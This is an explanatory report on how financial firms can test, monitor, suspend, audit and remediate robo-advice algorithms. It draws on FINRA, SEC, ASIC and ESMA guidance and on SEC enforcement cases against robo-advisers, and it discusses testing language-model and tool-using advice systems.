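Firms also need to watch for faults they did not think to test for. FINRA asks whether a firm has exception reports, which flag results that differ from what the firm expects. The invented firm could track how many new clients receive each portfolio. About 2% should get the 40% portfolio, but after the faulty update none do. If 100 clients join each week and the algorithm is working correctly, the chance of a week with none is 0.98^100, or 13%, so one such week is weak evidence of a fault. The chance of two in a row is below 2%. By then about four new clients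 have the wrong portfolio, instead of 200.

The fault could show up much sooner in existing clients' accounts. If the system automatically rebalanced them to the new target, it would buy £80,000 of shares for each of 200 clients like the one in the example, a total of £16 million. A limit on how much the system can trade without approval would stop most of these purchases.

Monitoring should also cover how advisers use the tool. FINRA asks whether firms review recommendations that differ from the tool's output. ESMA suggests checking for client profiles that changed shortly before a recommended investment. This could expose an adviser who edits a client's answers until the tool produces the preferred portfolio.

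If an error is likely to cause losses or break the law, ASIC expects the firm to stop giving advice until it has fixed the problem. Rebalancing has to stop too. In the invented example, it bought the client another £8,000 of shares after the market had fallen. A named person should be able to order the shutdown without waiting for a committee. Meanwhile, the reviewing advisers could continue by hand from the approved table, which is another advantage of a hybrid service.

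### Audit and redress

People who did not build the algorithm should check it. FINRA recommends that firms include staff from outside the business line when reviewing portfolios, and asks whether independent third parties test the methods. ASIC expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice, using judgement rather than just following a checklist. Neither requires an outside audit, although American pension law does for some computer models.

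In 2017, SEC examiners sent a robo-adviser a letter, also in the Morgan Lewis collection, that would make a good checklist for an auditor. The examiners asked for the formula behind each client's risk rating, the research showing which clients each portfolio suited, a description of changes to the live code, and any reports that flagged inconsistent answers. They also asked for the firm's rules for suspending trading and details of every past suspension. An auditor should also choose new test clients, because a firm that picks its own may choose cases it knows the tool will pass.

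When a firm finds a fault in its algorithm, ASIC says that suspending the algorithm is unlikely to be enough. It expects the firm to identify and contact clients who received bad advice and compensate those who lost money. The firm may also have to notify ASIC within 30 days. If the invented firm kept dated records of the answers, scores and table versions, it could list all 200 affected clients in one search; otherwise it might have to rebuild 10,000 cases. Clients who profited from the wrong portfolio have no loss to recover, but the firm still needs to tell them because they are taking more risk than they should.

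ASIC also advises firms to check whether their insurance would treat the losses from one faulty algorithm as a single claim. Money Management reports that lawyers have given the same warning.

### Enforcement cases since 2018

The main American cases over automated and hybrid services for retail clients involve a mixture of technical failures, conflicts of interest and misleading statements.

| Case | Coding or monitoring failure | Conflict of interest | What clients were not properly told |
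|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | No monitoring for certain trades | Not central | That the promised monitoring did not happen |
| Schwab, 2022 | None central to the case | Schwab earned money on clients' cash | That the cash would probably lower returns |
| Betterment, 2023 | Coding errors | Not central | That the software checked accounts less often |
| Vanguard, 2025 | None | Advisers could earn more by enrolling clients | The advisers' incentives |
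| Ally Invest, 2026 | None | Affiliates earned money on clients' cash | The conflict, and the limits of the investment method |

Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax bill. American investors lose this tax benefit if they make a wash sale, which means buying the same security within 30 days before or after the sale. Wealthfront told clients it would monitor their accounts for trades that might cause wash sales, but it did not. The SEC found that wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the enrolled accounts over more than three years. A daily search for repurchases within 30 days of a sale would have exposed the problem quickly.

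Betterment agreed in April 2023 to pay $9 million over problems with its automated tax-loss harvesting. It had not told clients that its software had gone from scanning accounts for losses every day to every other day, and coding errors stopped the software from harvesting some losses. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. Few clients would notice a missing $160, so monitoring the software is a better way to find such errors than waiting for complaints.

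At Schwab, the problem was the design. From March 2015 to November 2018, the firm advertised "optimal returns" despite its own data on the effect of holding cash, according to Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022).

Ally Invest's case was similar. From September 2019, its default robo-adviser account, which had no advisory fee, kept 30% of clients' money in cash, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. The firm's stated investment method applied only to the other 70%, as McDermott's *SEC charges investment adviser for alleged conflicts disclosure failures* (2026) explains. Ally's bank and brokerage affiliates earned revenue from the cash for nearly six years, and the SEC fined the firm $500,000, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits robo-advisor Ally Invest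 with $500K fine over cash allocation conflict* (2026).

In August 2025 Vanguard agreed to pay about $19.5 million because it had not adequately told clients that its advisers had financial incentives to enrol them in its hybrid service. This is the same service in which researchers found that advisers had almost no influence on portfolios. Technical tests of the algorithm would not have detected the disclosure failure, because it concerned what clients were told about the advisers' incentives.

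The Schwab and Ally software would also have passed a test of whether it worked as its designers intended. To catch that kind of problem, a reviewer has to ask why the portfolio holds so much cash and who profits from it. This is a strong reason for technical oversight to cover the design document and the firm's sources of income as well as the code.

None of these cases involved a table that matched clients to the wrong risk level, but this does not show that such faults are rare, because a regulator can more easily prove that a firm broke a written promise than that thousands of portfolios were unsuitable. The SEC may now be even less likely to look for technical faults. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2025) describes a "back to basics" focus on traditional investor fraud.

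### Systems that learn, write or act

FINRA, the SEC staff and ASIC wrote their guidance before firms could use today's language models, and ESMA's list is largely the same as ASIC's. Most of the controls still make sense for these models, but testing is much harder.

A lookup table gives the same answer every time, so one test per case is enough, but a language model may give different answers to the same case. Suppose it recommends 40% in shares for one client on most runs, but 80% on one run in 200. A single test would almost certainly miss this, and even 100 runs would miss it 61% of the time. The firm would need 598 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If the error were equally likely for every client, about 50 out of 10,000 clients would receive the wrong advice.

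The paired test also needs many runs, because a single bad result does not show whether the error is rare or common. Putting a fixed limit outside the model takes less work. A short program could reject any proposal with more than 40% in shares for a client who needs the money in four years, regardless of the model's explanation. The firm can test that program as thoroughly as a lookup table. However, the limit does not check the explanation itself, which can still mislead the client.

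Supplier updates are another problem. A firm that uses a model over the internet may find that the supplier has replaced it with a version that handles the same answers differently. The firm can ask for a fixed version and repeat its tests before moving to a new one. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the firm may have to finish its tests by the supplier's deadline.

A model can also become less reliable without anybody changing it, which engineers call drift. The relationships it learned between assets can break down when markets change. A model trained mostly on people in their thirties may work well until the firm starts advertising to retirees. The firm therefore needs to monitor who its clients are as well as what advice they receive. If a model retrains itself on new data, the firm needs to apply the same controls each time as it would for a code change, even if no programmer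 was involved.

Systems that act through tools can do more damage, because they might look up a client's account, calculate a portfolio and place the orders themselves. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task goes entirely right only about 82% of the time. The system could also recommend the right portfolio and then buy the wrong fund, so firms need to test more than the final recommendation. They can test the whole sequence on dummy accounts, log each action, and require a separate program to check the system's orders against the approved allocation before they reach the broker.

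A test before launch applies only to the model, data, instructions and tools that the firm tested. The firm can easily confirm that a fixed table hasn't changed since then, but it has to keep testing a system that learns, or one that a supplier keeps updating, for as long as the system gives advice.

### What a small firm can do with a licensed tool

In one of ASIC's examples, a licensed firm hires another company to build its advice platform. The firm is responsible for monitoring the algorithm and for the advice, while the builder needs no licence because it does not advise clients. FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* similarly makes American brokers responsible for recommendations based on the tools they offer, whether or not someone helped the customer to use them.

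| Control | What a small firm can do | What only the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and assumptions | Decide which clients the tool suits; approve the portfolios | Explain how the model works and what data it uses |
| Tests before launch | Run invented clients through the ordinary screens | Test the code and run thousands of cases automatically |
| Filters | Decide whom to turn away; take those clients itself | Build the questions and alerts into the tool |
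| Changes | Repeat its tests after each update | Give notice, control access to the code and keep old versions |
| Monitoring | Check a few invented clients daily; track its own portfolios | Compare results across all the firms that use the tool |
| Suspension | Stop using the tool and advise by hand | Switch off or repair a fault for everyone |
| Audit | Review a sample of its own files | Let an independent expert examine the code |
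| Redress | Contact and compensate its clients | Identify which version each firm was using |

A small firm can run the paired test on the example table by filling in the questionnaire five times, changing only the date when the client needs the money. At five minutes each, this takes 25 minutes. If the firm has 500 clients, a fault affecting 2% of them would mean ten unsuitable portfolios and an avoidable loss of £200,000 in the same market fall. The firm therefore has little excuse for not repeating the test after every update.

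Tracking its own results would help the small firm much less. A firm with five new clients a week would need 40 weeks to see the 200 cases that a larger firm sees in two weeks. A supplier that serves 20 of these small firms sees 100 new clients a week, so it could spot the missing portfolio as quickly as the larger firm.

The small firm therefore depends on its supplier for several controls, which the contract needs to cover. According to the National Law Review, SEC examiners have suggested that advisers who use another company's platform under their own name should have policies on how the provider tests its algorithms. Advance notice of changes is probably the most important term, because a firm that doesn't know about an update won't know to repeat its tests. The firm should also ask for a test account, access to old versions and prompt warning of faults that other customers find. A supplier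 may refuse to show a small customer its code, but if it won't say when the algorithm changes, the firm can't properly supervise the tool and should choose another one.
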